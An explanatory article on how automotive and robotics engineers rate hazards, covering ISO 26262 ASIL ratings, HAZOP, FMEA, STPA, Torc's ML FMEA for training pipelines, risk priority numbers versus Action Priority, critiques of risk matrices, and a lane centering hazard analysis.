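# Risk matrices and hazard analysis for machine learning in cars and robots

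## How engineers rate hazards, and what machine learning changes

In a hazard analysis, a team lists the ways a machine could hurt someone, rates each one, and uses the ratings to decide how much protection the machine needs. Carmakers do much of this work under ISO 26262, an international standard that dates from 2011 and draws on older practice in aerospace and the process industries. Robot makers use closely related methods.

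Engineers developed these methods for parts that wear out and programs that people write. Many cars and robots now also contain machine learning components, whose behaviour comes from data. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, engineers show a neural network many labelled images and adjust it until most of its answers are right, without writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Such a component can fail in ways that the older worksheets don't cover.

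### Hazards, hazardous events and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm here means injury to people. Schildbach (2018) notes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the standard does not cover damage to the car itself.

Engineers rate hazardous events, which are combinations of a hazard and a particular situation. One hazard can produce dozens of them. For example, both headlights going out is a hazard, but how dangerous it is depends on when and where it happens. At noon the driver may not notice. The consultancy Kugler Maag uses the example of lights that go out in the dark on a winding country road.

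Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The simplest tool for rating it is a risk matrix, a table with severity along one side, probability along the other and a priority level in each cell. MIL-STD-882, the American military's system safety standard, uses levels of this kind, which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes as a mix of qualitative and quantitative definitions. For the headlights, a team would find the row for a fatal crash and the column for, say, "remote", and read the priority from the cell where they meet. The ISO 26262 table is a risk matrix with three factors instead of two.

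### Finding what can go wrong

A team can rate only the events it has thought of, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a procedure for prompting people to think of them. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* traces it to chemical plants, where engineers applied it to flows of material. They would take a pipe and a guide word such as "no" or "more", and ask what would happen if nothing flowed or too much did. In a car, the team asks the same questions about functions and signals.

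VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a volume from the German Association of the Automotive Industry, gives the procedure in four steps. The team agrees on the scope and on who does what. It then gathers the design documents and picks its guide words. The HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, suggests eleven, and teams adapt the list to the system, as they must for a camera that interprets a road. In the analysis proper they divide the system into smaller parts, state what each part should do and apply the guide words one at a time. For every deviation they note causes, consequences, existing protection and anything they should add. Writing up the results is the last step. A moderator runs the sessions, and the other members need to know both the vehicle and its software. One row from VDA's worked example, a phone app that unlocks a car, looks like this:

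| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong signal sent | Software bug, tampering | Unauthorised opening, safety risk | Authentication, encryption |

The row has no rating because HAZOP identifies deviations but does not assess their risk, which requires another method. VDA adds that HAZOP identifies only some of the problems that arise between components.

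Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The team lists each part or function, the ways it can fail, and what each failure does to the rest of the system. Teams usually also score severity, occurrence and detection, and for decades they multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works from the top down. The team first diagrams what controls the vehicle and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe in a given context even if every part works, such as a braking command that comes too late.

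ISO 26262 suggests brainstorming, checklists, FMEA and field studies for finding hazards. Hawkins writes that none of these has proved particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider, and that engineers in that field most often use HAZOP and STPA.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

The rating step in ISO 26262 goes by the name of hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. The team gives every hazardous event three ratings, whose classes Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce from the standard:

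| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light and moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | – |
| Exposure (E) | Very low probability | Low | Medium | High |
| Controllability (C) | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | – |

Each scale also has a zero class. For severity it covers events that injure nobody, for exposure it covers situations too unlikely to be credible, and for controllability it covers events that anyone could control. One method in the standard bases severity on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade trauma, and reserves S3 for events with more than a 10 per cent chance of injuries in the top two grades. Controllability ratings assume an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training, though the reactions of passengers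 and bystanders can also count.

Exposure measures how often a car is in a given situation, such as driving on a dark and winding road. Neither exposure nor any other part of the table includes the probability that the headlights fail. The table's output, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), determines how hard the developer must work to keep that probability low.

The levels run from A, the lowest, to D. QM, for quality management, is below A. Schildbach's shortcut reproduces the whole table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives QM.

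Suppose a team rates the headlight failure on the country road as S3, because leaving the road at speed can kill the car's occupants. It chooses E3, because drivers meet such roads at night fairly often, and C2, because most of them could brake in time. The sum is 8, so the event gets ASIL B. On a lit city street, the same failure might be S2, E4 and C1, which adds up to 7 and gives ASIL A. The hazard takes the worst of its ratings, which here is B.

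Of the 36 combinations, 18 are rated QM, eight A, six B and three C. Only S3 with E4 and C3 is rated D. A potentially fatal event can be rated QM if the situation is rare and drivers can usually cope. Becker and colleagues stress that this rating does not make the harm any less severe. The sum is only a way to remember the table. The classes are ranks, so a sum of 10 does not mean that an event is a quarter riskier than one with a sum of 8.

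The lookup is mechanical, so engineers use judgement only in choosing the three inputs. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that an expert has to weigh traffic situations, vehicle dynamics, how a cause propagates, and what a human could still do about it. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes tables that relate speed and collision type to severity, and a German industry catalogue of exposure ratings. Controllability ratings often depend on the opinion of experienced test drivers, backed by statistics. The same paper quotes a warning that higher levels cost much more to develop for, so the industry always has an incentive to choose lower ratings. A change of one class on any scale is enough to move an event to a different level.

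Automation leaves engineers much less discretion in rating controllability. Schildbach notes that the rating generally rises to C3 if the person in the car is asleep, is blind or has never learned to drive. The sum rule then gives every S3 event at least ASIL A, even in rare situations, except those rated E0. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps the table but proposes backing the C rating with recorded evidence from fault-injection tests and observers, so that a reviewer can trace the basis for the rating.

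### What each class obliges a developer to do

For each hazardous event with an ASIL, the team writes a safety goal, usually to prevent the malfunction or reduce its effects. The team gives the goal the event's ASIL and applies the same level to every requirement, circuit and program that serves the goal. A component that serves several goals gets the highest of their levels. But the standard allows lower levels where two sufficiently independent elements can each meet the requirement alone.

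*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes an ASIL as a degree of rigour. For each development task, the standard lists methods and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each ASIL. The following table combines examples from that paper, Schildbach and VDA. The last column gives the target rate for random hardware failures.

| Class | Sum | What the developer must do | Failures per billion hours |
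|---|---|---|---|
| QM | 6 or less | Follow ordinary quality management; no special safety measures | No target |
| ASIL A | 7 | Set a safety goal and follow the ISO 26262 process in its least strict form | No target |
| ASIL B | 8 | Add a fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its causes, and a safety analysis of the software | 100 |
| ASIL C | 9 | Apply more methods, such as software that sheds functions gracefully after an error | 100 |
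| ASIL D | 10 | Apply the strictest set, including independent parallel redundancy in the software | 10 |

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* lists the loss of the rear lights on both sides as ASIL A, and failure of the brake lights or rear-view camera as ASIL B. An airbag that goes off without a crash is ASIL D, as are some kinds of unwanted braking or steering.

A developer can skip the process only in exceptional cases, most commonly by showing that a component is already proven in use. This requires an observed rate below one incident per billion hours for ASIL D, and below a thousand incidents per billion hours for ASIL A. Few learned components could meet this requirement, particularly since retraining changes the component after the developer has started counting its hours.

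### The four standards

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, including how to rate possible attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

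*Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. Analysts therefore also rate severity, exposure and controllability for hazards that involve no malfunction, which are outside the scope of ISO 26262 itself.

### Why machine learning fits these tools badly

Some of the misfit between hazard analysis and machine learning affects all software. Hardware fails at random, at rates that manufacturers can measure. According to Schildbach, software errors are usually systematic. They stem from a wrong requirement or a coding bug, so the program fails whenever the same conditions recur. VDA published its volume because companies still mostly analyse software with methods made for hardware, and it singles out FMEA. A team doing an FMEA can examine only the functions and states it knows about at the time, so it misses risks from states that nobody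 specified or modelled. Software has many such states, because its parts interact and its behaviour depends on what happened before. Analysts also overlook operating conditions and interfaces.

Another difficulty is that, according to VDA, no statistically sound failure probabilities exist for software functions. Yet one of its examples, an over-the-air update for a safety-critical control unit, multiplies probabilities for the download, the integrity check, the installation and the restart to get a 98.3 per cent chance of success. The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are illustrative guesses, so the decimal place is not meaningful.

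A learned component also has no line-by-line specification to check. Under ISO 26262, engineers work from safety goal to requirement to code to test, and at each step a reviewer can check whether the lower level fulfils the higher one. In a pedestrian detector, the requirement to detect pedestrians is implemented by a very large set of numerical weights, and a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading them. Schildbach lists as an open problem that developers who use deep learning can hardly enforce or verify safety goals that they set in advance. This problem affects HAZOP less than FMEA, because a team can ask what follows from a missing or late detection without knowing how the network produced it.

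Learned components can also make mistakes when nothing has malfunctioned. A detector can miss a pedestrian in a carnival costume even though its weights are unchanged and its chip is working. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) lists failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs as causes of hazardous behaviour in fault-free systems, and names machine learning as a case where they matter. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. A HARA that starts from a list of malfunctions may therefore leave out cases like the costumed pedestrian.

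Most detectors attach a confidence score to each answer, but networks can give high scores to wrong answers, so a monitor that reacts only to low scores will miss some errors. An FMEA team that credits such a monitor under "detection" overestimates its ability to catch errors. Any plan in which the car returns control to the driver when the score drops has the same flaw.

Accuracy also falls when conditions differ from those in the training data. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* argues that safety work needs tests on such inputs. A detector whose training images show mostly dry summer streets will probably do worse in snow at dusk, and the problem will affect every car that runs it. Adding a second copy of the detector does not help. Separately written software is also a doubtful safeguard. Schildbach reports from earlier studies that independent teams working on the same program are likely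 to make the same errors.

These weaknesses cause particular trouble for the exposure rating. The ISO 26262 table treats the failure and the situation as coinciding by chance. That is reasonable for headlights, which are no more likely to burn out on a winding road than on a straight one. But when a learned component fails, the situation is often the cause. ISO 21448 calls circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour "triggering conditions".

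Suppose a car spends 2 per cent of its driving time on dark, wet roads, and its detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred there and one in a hundred thousand elsewhere. If pedestrians appear at the same rate in both settings, about 95 per cent of all misses happen on the dark, wet roads, where a driver also has the least time to step in. A team that follows the table would still give that situation a lower exposure class because it is uncommon, which lowers the ASIL.

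## Scoring failures in the training of a self-driving truck

A detector that misses pedestrians on dark, wet roads has often been trained on too few images of such roads. To prevent this, an engineer has to examine how the team gathered the images, prepared them and tested the result. Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, and an engineer from the testing company TÜV Rheinland published a method for doing so in April 2025. Their paper, *Introducing The ML FMEA* by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, treats training as a production line whose product is the model. It applies the process FMEA, which manufacturers use to identify what can go wrong at each station of a factory.

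The method exists because current standards call for an analysis of the training process but hardly explain how to do one. ISO 21448 has an annex on analysing how developers train their algorithms. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists an FMEA of the process among its methods but gives little further guidance.

### From data request to feedback

The production line has eleven steps. Schmitt and colleagues list three to six failures for each step, 37 in all, and at least one remedy for nearly every failure. The table gives one example per step.

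| Step | What can go wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data, or asks too late | Define the problem clearly; state the season, region and weather |
| 2. Collect data | The recordings contain few rare events | Sample a wide variety of scenarios |
| 3. Ingest data | Camera and lidar clocks disagree | Time-stamp the data and cross-check the sensors |
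| 4. Validate data | Nobody notices a dirty lens | Compare readings with a recorded baseline |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values biases the model | Follow a standard cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model memorises its examples (overfitting) | Train and test on several different splits of the data |
| 7. Tune model | The training settings are poor | Search the settings systematically |
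| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure of performance | Use several measures and study the errors |
| 9. Deploy model | The team cannot return to an earlier version | Build in a rollback |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse feedback | Performance drifts and nobody notices | Monitor for drift and retrain |

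Late data come up at each of the first three steps. Schmitt and colleagues mention the change of seasons as an example. For instance, a team might plan to release a new detector in November and send out its data request in May. If the collection trucks record from June to August, the images show dry roads and a high sun, but in November the truck drives in low sun and spray, past people in dark coats. The cause is the timing of the request, the failure is a model trained on the wrong season, and the effect is that the truck detects a person on the hard shoulder late or not at all.

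The suggested remedy is to attach constraints to the request, such as a season, a region, a time of day or a type of precipitation. An engineer at step 4 can then count the images by month and reject a set that contains only summer images. This would catch the error, but a team that needs November footage in July would still have to wait, find older recordings or keep the truck off the road in those conditions. The last option is a decision about the operational design domain, which people outside the training team usually make.

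Labels are another source of failure. Suppose annotators draw a box around a cyclist only when the whole bicycle is visible. The detector then learns to ignore cyclists half hidden behind a parked van. An engineer who sees these misses in testing may conclude that the model needs more training data, but more data labelled the same way will not help. In Torc's public talk *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (June 2025), a panellist used systematic annotation errors to make this point, arguing that a team can go back through the steps to find which part of the process went wrong instead of vaguely calling for better data.

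None of the original eleven steps is dedicated to labelling, which appears only in a medical imaging example under preprocessing. A year later, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added a step for constructing the "ground truth", the answers that the model should learn. This version also covers reward signals, which replace labels when a system learns by trial and error.

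A less obvious problem at step 10 is that the test data can be too similar to the training data. A truck's camera records many frames per second, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the team shuffles all the frames and sets aside a tenth for testing, nearly every test frame has a near-duplicate in the training set. The detector then scores well because it was trained on almost the same images. Schmitt and colleagues therefore call for a test set that a team collects and curates independently. The cross-validation they recommend at step 6, which repeats the test on different portions of the data, doesn't solve this problem if every portion comes from the same drives.

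Some of the other remedies are weaker. The paper suggests automating feature engineering to address incorrect scaling of the data, but feature engineering is the construction of useful inputs from raw data, which is a different task. It suggests keeping records of every transformation to address inadequate feature engineering, which helps people find a mistake afterwards but does not prevent it. It also suggests tuning the settings to address a poor choice of algorithm, but tuning will not make an unsuitable algorithm suitable. Torc's speakers had a better answer by June, when they advised teams to clarify the problem, document what data they have, and train two or three candidate models to compare them.

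Torc also published the analysis as a downloadable spreadsheet. It uses guide words, much as a HAZOP does. At the preprocessing step, for instance, the word "missing" leads to the failure "insufficient data preprocessing", then to poor handling of missing values as its cause, and then to the standard cleaning procedure. Schmitt and colleagues filled in the columns for steps, failures, causes and remedies but left the ratings to the user, since the severity of a failure depends on what the model does in the vehicle.

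### The risk priority number

A team that cannot work on all 37 failures at once needs an order of priority. The spreadsheet has a column for the traditional answer, the risk priority number, whose three ratings each run from 1 to 10:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A severity of 10 means that the failure can kill, and an occurrence of 10 means that it is very likely. The detection scale confuses newcomers because a 10 means that the existing checks will almost certainly miss the failure. The lowest possible combined score is 1 and the highest is 1,000.

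Here are two rows with invented ratings. In the first, the team decides that summer-only data could lead to a fatal collision (10), that such a gap occurs now and then (4) and that its checks would almost certainly find it (2). The score is 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. In the second, careless labels cause a learned rain sensor to run the wipers on dry glass. This is a nuisance (4), happens slightly more often (5) and can slip past the tests (6), so the score is 4 × 5 × 6 = 120. A team that works down the list from the highest score will fix the wiper problem before the gap in the data.

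Experienced teams knew about this problem. The trade magazine Quality Digest gave a similar pair in January 2020. Ratings of 10, 8 and 3 give 240, and so do ratings of 3, 8 and 10, but only the first failure can kill a customer. The magazine adds that in earlier practice, any severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the score. A team that followed this rule would not have overlooked the pedestrian, but it would have been relying on the severity rating rather than the score to find the most important cases.

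The trouble comes from multiplying ranks. Like the ISO 26262 classes, the ratings are ordinal, so they give only an order. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that people readily multiply the numbers that stand for "high" and "moderate", though nobody would try to multiply the words. If the team renumbered the top severity class from 10 to 20, the order of the classes and the truck itself would be unchanged, but the summer-only data would score 160 and move ahead of the wipers.

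Scores on the older occurrence scale were not proportional to the probabilities they represented. According to Quality Digest, a failure with a probability of at least 50 per cent scored 10, and one that happened no more than once in 1.5 million opportunities scored 1. The first failure is at least 750,000 times as likely as the second, but its risk priority number is only ten times as high if their other scores are equal.

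Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are also possible scores. Each score is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, so it cannot have a prime factor larger than 7. This rules out 11, 13, 22 and hundreds of other values. The gaps can be large, and the next highest score after 1,000 is 900.

Many different failures share a score. There are 21 combinations of ratings that give 80, from a lethal failure that the team will probably catch to a trivial one that it will probably miss. Slides by VDA and its American counterpart, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG and VDA, 2019), use a score of 80 to show that the product of the ratings does not distinguish such combinations.

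### The Action Priority table

The slides introduced a joint handbook in which the two associations dropped the risk priority number and replaced its multiplication with a lookup called Action Priority. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the German association's quality management centre, VDA QMC, explains that part of their motive was that suppliers selling to both European and North American carmakers had to rate failures on two different sets of tables. The new handbook has one set.

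A team still rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, then looks up the combination in a table that assigns High, Medium or Low to each of the 1,000 possibilities. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. If the result is High, the team must either improve its controls or write down why the present ones are acceptable, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from the software company Relyence.

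The first two rows below are the truck examples. The others are cases from Quality Digest.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | High |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 | Low |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 448 | High |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 112 | High |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 | Low |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

The table corrects the old score's most embarrassing fault by reversing the order of the two truck failures, so that the potentially fatal one comes first.

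The rows with a severity of 7 come from a drilling machine. Workers sometimes placed a metal part crookedly, so the holes ended up in the wrong place. The factory then ran an electric current through the points where the part should touch its holder, and the drill would not start unless all of them made contact. The change cost about $25, and mounting errors disappeared. The detection rating fell from 8 to 2, but the priority stayed High because the occurrence rating was still 8. The risk priority number fell from 448 to 112, which arguably describes what the factory achieved better than the unchanged priority does.

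Quality Digest sees some merit in the result, because workers still had to reposition crooked parts. The case for discounting detection is stronger for a truck, because once a flawed model is on the road, the development check meant to find the flaw has already failed. Krisper objects to the detection factor in the old score on similar grounds, asking whether a hazard becomes less severe just because someone can detect it.

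In the last row, a failure that can kill and that no check would find still gets a Low, because an occurrence of 1 means that the failure cannot physically happen. For example, two parts may be shaped so that nobody can assemble them backwards. Few failures in training can be ruled out like this. Torc lists one under deployment, in which a model keeps learning on the road and picks up something wrong that nobody has tested. Switching off learning in the vehicle makes this failure impossible. Gaps in the data cannot be ruled out, because a team can reduce them but cannot show that the trucks have recorded everything they will ever meet.

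The new occurrence ratings depend on the kind of prevention a team has in place and don't require a failure probability, which suits machine learning because sound probabilities are scarce there. Some of the handbook's limits also carry over. In a process FMEA, inspection by people cannot receive a detection rating better than 6, so a team should not claim a 2 if its only check on its labels is a colleague looking through the images. However, a factory engineer who calls a control "highly effective" can draw on decades of experience with jigs and sensors, while nobody has a comparable record for "diverse and representative sampling".

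Torc's 2025 spreadsheet has a column for the risk priority number, six years after the handbook replaced it with the Action Priority. The method doesn't depend on the older number, and a team could look up the Action Priority from the same three ratings. Schmitt and colleagues reported in 2026 that the traditional criteria for those ratings were ambiguous when teams applied them to training, and they supplied new criteria written for machine learning.

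### Cox's case against risk matrices

Action Priority is easier to defend than the old product of ratings, but it still uses coarse ratings to sort failures into a few levels. Risk matrices do the same, and *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is a prominent critique of their mathematics.

Cox found that a typical matrix has poor resolution. It may be able to rank correctly and unambiguously fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Often both hazards fall on the same level. In a related effect, which Cox calls range compression, very different risks get identical ratings. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an account of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil industry, gives the example of a matrix whose top category begins at $20 million. That matrix rates a $20 million loss as equal to a $50 billion loss,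 roughly the scale of BP's after the Macondo blowout.

Action Priority can also give the same rating to very different failures. It has only three levels, whereas the risk priority number had 120 possible values, and its table offers no way to rank two failures that are both rated High. AIAG and VDA intended the levels to show how urgently a team should act, so a tie is not an error. But a team with thirty Highs and time for only ten still has to choose which ten to address.

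Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses MIL-STD-882C, an older edition of the American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The matrix rates the small leak a medium risk because its severity counts as negligible, and it rates the large one high. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

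Errors like this become systematic when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. To see why, suppose a fleet operator uses a two-by-two matrix in which an annual probability above 0.5 and a loss above $500,000 each count as high. The operator rates a risk Low if neither is high, Medium if one is, and High if both are.

| Risk | Annual probability | Loss | Expected loss per year | Matrix level |
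|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| B | 0.10 | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| C | 0.40 | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| D | 0.30 | $450,000 | $135,000 | Low |

C and D each cost the operator about twice as much as A or B, but the matrix ranks them lower. It misranks all four pairings of a Medium with a Low, while tossing a coin for each would get about two right. This is what Cox means by calling matrices "worse than useless" in such conditions. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that ranking errors can occur even when probability and impact are independent, and that a negative correlation makes them more likely.

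The four risks in the table were chosen to show how the matrix can fail, and it could perform well on a different set. If the more frequent events were also the more severe ones, most of the risks would fall in the low-low or high-high cells and the matrix would usually rank them correctly. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful in that case, but warns that negative correlation between frequency and severity may be common, for example where a list mixes rare disasters with frequent small losses. Driving failures usually follow this pattern, since trucks scrape mirrors far more often than they kill people.

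Small choices in the design of a matrix also matter. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel varied the boundaries between categories and found that a slight change could reorder the risks considerably. They also looked at 30 oil industry papers that recommended matrices and included an example. A low score meant a more serious risk in five of the papers and a less serious one in the other 25. The direction of numbering should not affect a ranking, but it can when scores are multiplied.

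### Replacing the ratings with quantities

Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Krisper proposes abandoning the matrices and lists 24 problems with them, from vague category labels to the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Krisper finds that most of these problems disappear or become manageable if engineers work with real quantities.

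In Krisper's alternative, the team estimates a plausible range for each factor in ordinary units, such as events per year. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of values from these ranges and combines them into a curve that gives the probability of exceeding any given loss. The team compares this curve with the losses it is prepared to accept.

For the summer-only data, the engineers might estimate that 2 to 10 per cent of releases have a seasonal gap and that their checks miss 5 to 40 per cent of those gaps. Multiplying the two low estimates and then the two high ones gives a range of 0.1 to 4 per cent of releases reaching the road with the flaw, a forty-fold difference. A manager who sees this range will probably, and rightly, ask for better evidence about the checks. An occurrence score of 4 and a detection score of 2 would not show this uncertainty.

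The obvious objection is that the percentages in this example are guesses, just as the ratings were. Krisper answers that a range at least shows how little the team knows. That is a fair reply as long as the range stays in the final report. If someone replaces it with its midpoint, the result is still a guess, but its decimal places may make it more convincing than a rating of 4.

Krisper also concedes that quantitative methods do not solve every problem. A numerical model can omit an important factor as easily as a matrix can. Accidents may happen years after the assessment, often when the people who made it have left, so analysts get little feedback whichever method they use. Krisper also has an interest in promoting quantitative methods, because he belongs to a group developing a quantitative risk tool.

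### The defence

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, replies to Cox point by point. Talbot is a consultant who promotes software for making risk matrices, so both sides have a commercial interest. Talbot begins with Cox's conclusion, which recommends caution, though many critics cite it as a condemnation. Talbot then argues that the studies test badly designed matrices in isolation, while competent analysts combine matrices with statistics, threat assessments and other evidence.

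To deal with the matrix's limited resolution, Talbot suggests that someone with 200 risks first merge related ones, which usually leaves 30 to 50. The most important 20 or so can then be placed on a five-by-five matrix without much trouble. This might work for a list the size of Torc's, which has 37 training failures, though a team that adapts it to a real truck will soon have more rows.

Talbot's reply on negative correlation is less convincing. Talbot writes that negative correlation is a problem for all risk assessment, because earthquakes and slippery floors need different management regardless of their scores. They do need different management, but the fleet operator in the example above could rank the risks correctly by multiplying two real numbers, so the matrix causes the error. Talbot agrees with the critics that multiplying likelihood and consequence scores is a mistake, an objection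 that also applies to the risk priority number.

A stronger defence is that people talk to each other when they fill in the table. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* describes discussion of a design, its functions and its risks as the important point of the exercise. Torc's speakers said much the same about their own method. In their experience, machine learning developers and safety assessors use different vocabularies and misunderstand each other, and the spreadsheet gives them a common vocabulary. If an assessor asks in a meeting what month the images come from, the question may prevent the November failure even if everyone then gives that failure the wrong score. However, this defends the worksheet more than the score, because a team could hold the same meeting and leave the rating columns empty.

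Neither side has much evidence about how risk matrices affect actual decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Talbot points out that many successful and many unsuccessful organisations use them.

The best experiments test only whether people understand a matrix when they see one. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,699 people online about two hypothetical flood risks. Some participants saw a matrix and others read a short paragraph with the same information. The matrix was not always better than the paragraph. When each level was five times as likely as the one before, it helped to label the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, because people tend to assume that levels labelled 1 to 5 rise in equal steps. Engineers might do better than these participants, who were members of the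 public, but the paper cites a survey in which professional ecologists also had difficulty with logarithmic graphs. An FMEA team can easily apply this finding by printing the quantity that each rating stands for next to the rating.

### What a priority table leaves out

Each row in any of these tables has one severity rating, and somebody has to decide which situation it refers to. The harm from a seasonal gap in the data, like the harm from failed headlights, depends on the road, and the training team cannot use the data pipeline to decide which situation applies. ASIL ratings at least start from situations. Torc's speakers said that severity ratings come from the FMEA of the whole vehicle, and that the method does not replace a hazard analysis. The panellist who spoke as a safety assessor would object if a team skipped that analysis. In the 2026 version, Schmitt and colleagues added a "Step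 Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before it requests any data. They illustrate the additions with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

The table also has no place to record a connection between occurrence and detection. In the November example, the team gave detection a 2 because its validation step usually works. Suppose that step catches nine gaps in ten on average. If the test images come from the same summer drives as the training images, the detector will score well and the step will catch almost none of the seasonal gaps, because the cause of the failure also disables the check. The detection rating for this row should then be 9 or 10, which raises the risk priority number from 80 to 360 or 400. The Action Priority stays at High either way, so a team that looks only at the level would not notice that its main safeguard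 is missing.

Failures in separate rows can also combine. Slightly outdated images, slightly careless labels and a slightly dirty lens may each deserve a Low priority, but all three can affect the truck's detection of a pedestrian in a dark coat on a wet evening at once. An FMEA considers one failure at a time, and adding up the priority levels would not help because they are labels without numerical values.

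Some failures have no row because nobody has written one. An audience member at Torc's talk asked how the method handles unknown unknowns in perception. The panel answered that a team of experts going through the process step by step will think of some of them, and that no single tool will find them all. A sensible team will therefore add rows after every surprise on the road. Schmitt and colleagues similarly recommend that when a model fails in the field, its developers go back through the list, look for the step they neglected and update the template.

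## Rating automated lane centering in cars and buses

Rating the severity of a training failure requires a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which carmakers rarely publish. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center published one in 2018 for a generic lane centering system, with row-by-row ratings in the appendices. A study of buses followed in 2020.

A lane centering system steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane. Cameras or other sensors find the lane markings, a control module calculates how far the car is from its intended path, and the steering system makes the correction. Becker and colleagues had few records of how these systems fail. The federal crash databases had no code for crashes that lane centering might have caused, and the team found only 12 relevant complaints from owners and no recalls directly attributable to lane centering or lane keeping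 systems.

### What each method produced

| Method | What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 24 functions, with 7 guide words | 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard |
| STPA, step 1 | 6 control actions | 48 unsafe control actions |
| STPA, step 2 | Components and connections, with 26 guide words | 1,005 causal factors |
| FMEA | 13 components and connected systems | 53 failure modes and 211 possible faults |

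In the HAZOP, the team applied each guide word to each function. One function calculates the steering torque that returns the car to its path. With "less than intended", the torque is too low and the car drifts out of its lane. With "incorrect direction", the system steers the car out of its lane. With "locked function", the torque stays the same wherever the car is, so the car can drift out of its lane or the system can steer it out. Some combinations are harmless, such as checking the driver's attention more often than intended.

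STPA starts from commands. The team listed three that the control module gives (steer, engage, disengage) and three that the driver gives (switch on, switch off, resume steering), along with the circumstances that affect whether each command is safe. For the steering command, these are whether the movement brings the car towards its intended path or away from it, and whether another system, such as automatic lane changing, is commanding a movement in the same direction, the opposite direction, both or neither. The team checked each of the eight resulting combinations against nine ways a command can be wrong, such as missing, too strong or too late, which gave 72 cases for this command alone. Many overlapped, and an algorithm for simplifying logical statements reduced them to 11 unsafe control actions.

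Many lane centering systems have a safety feature that switches them off when the driver stops paying attention. One of the 48 unsafe control actions involves this feature working as designed, because, as Becker and colleagues point out, it could leave nobody steering. STPA led them to list the absence of any steering input as a separate hazard, which they later merged with improper handover between driver and system. STPA does not prioritize its results, and a 2025 proposal would rank them with a risk matrix.

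In the second step of STPA, the team looked for causes of each unsafe control action. About 60 per cent of the 1,005 causes are external disturbances or interference from neighbouring components, which include moisture, vibration and electrical noise. Only 29 are software errors, yet most of the owner complaints that gave a cause blamed a software error. Twelve complaints are very few and owners may misjudge the cause, but the contrast shows why the number of causes is a poor guide to risk. The team checked every sensor and cable against the same long list of disturbances, which was bound to produce many entries.

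The FMEA links component faults to the hazards. For example, the control module may fail to calculate the torque because of a short circuit, a broken connection or corrupted software parameters. The team did not score occurrence or detection, because those scores require data from a specific design and the system was generic.

The team combined the HAZOP and STPA results into five hazards, each with its own safety goal:

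- The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane.
- The system steers too much and the car leaves its lane.
- The system switches off unexpectedly.
- Driver and system hand over control improperly.
- The system interferes with other vehicle systems.

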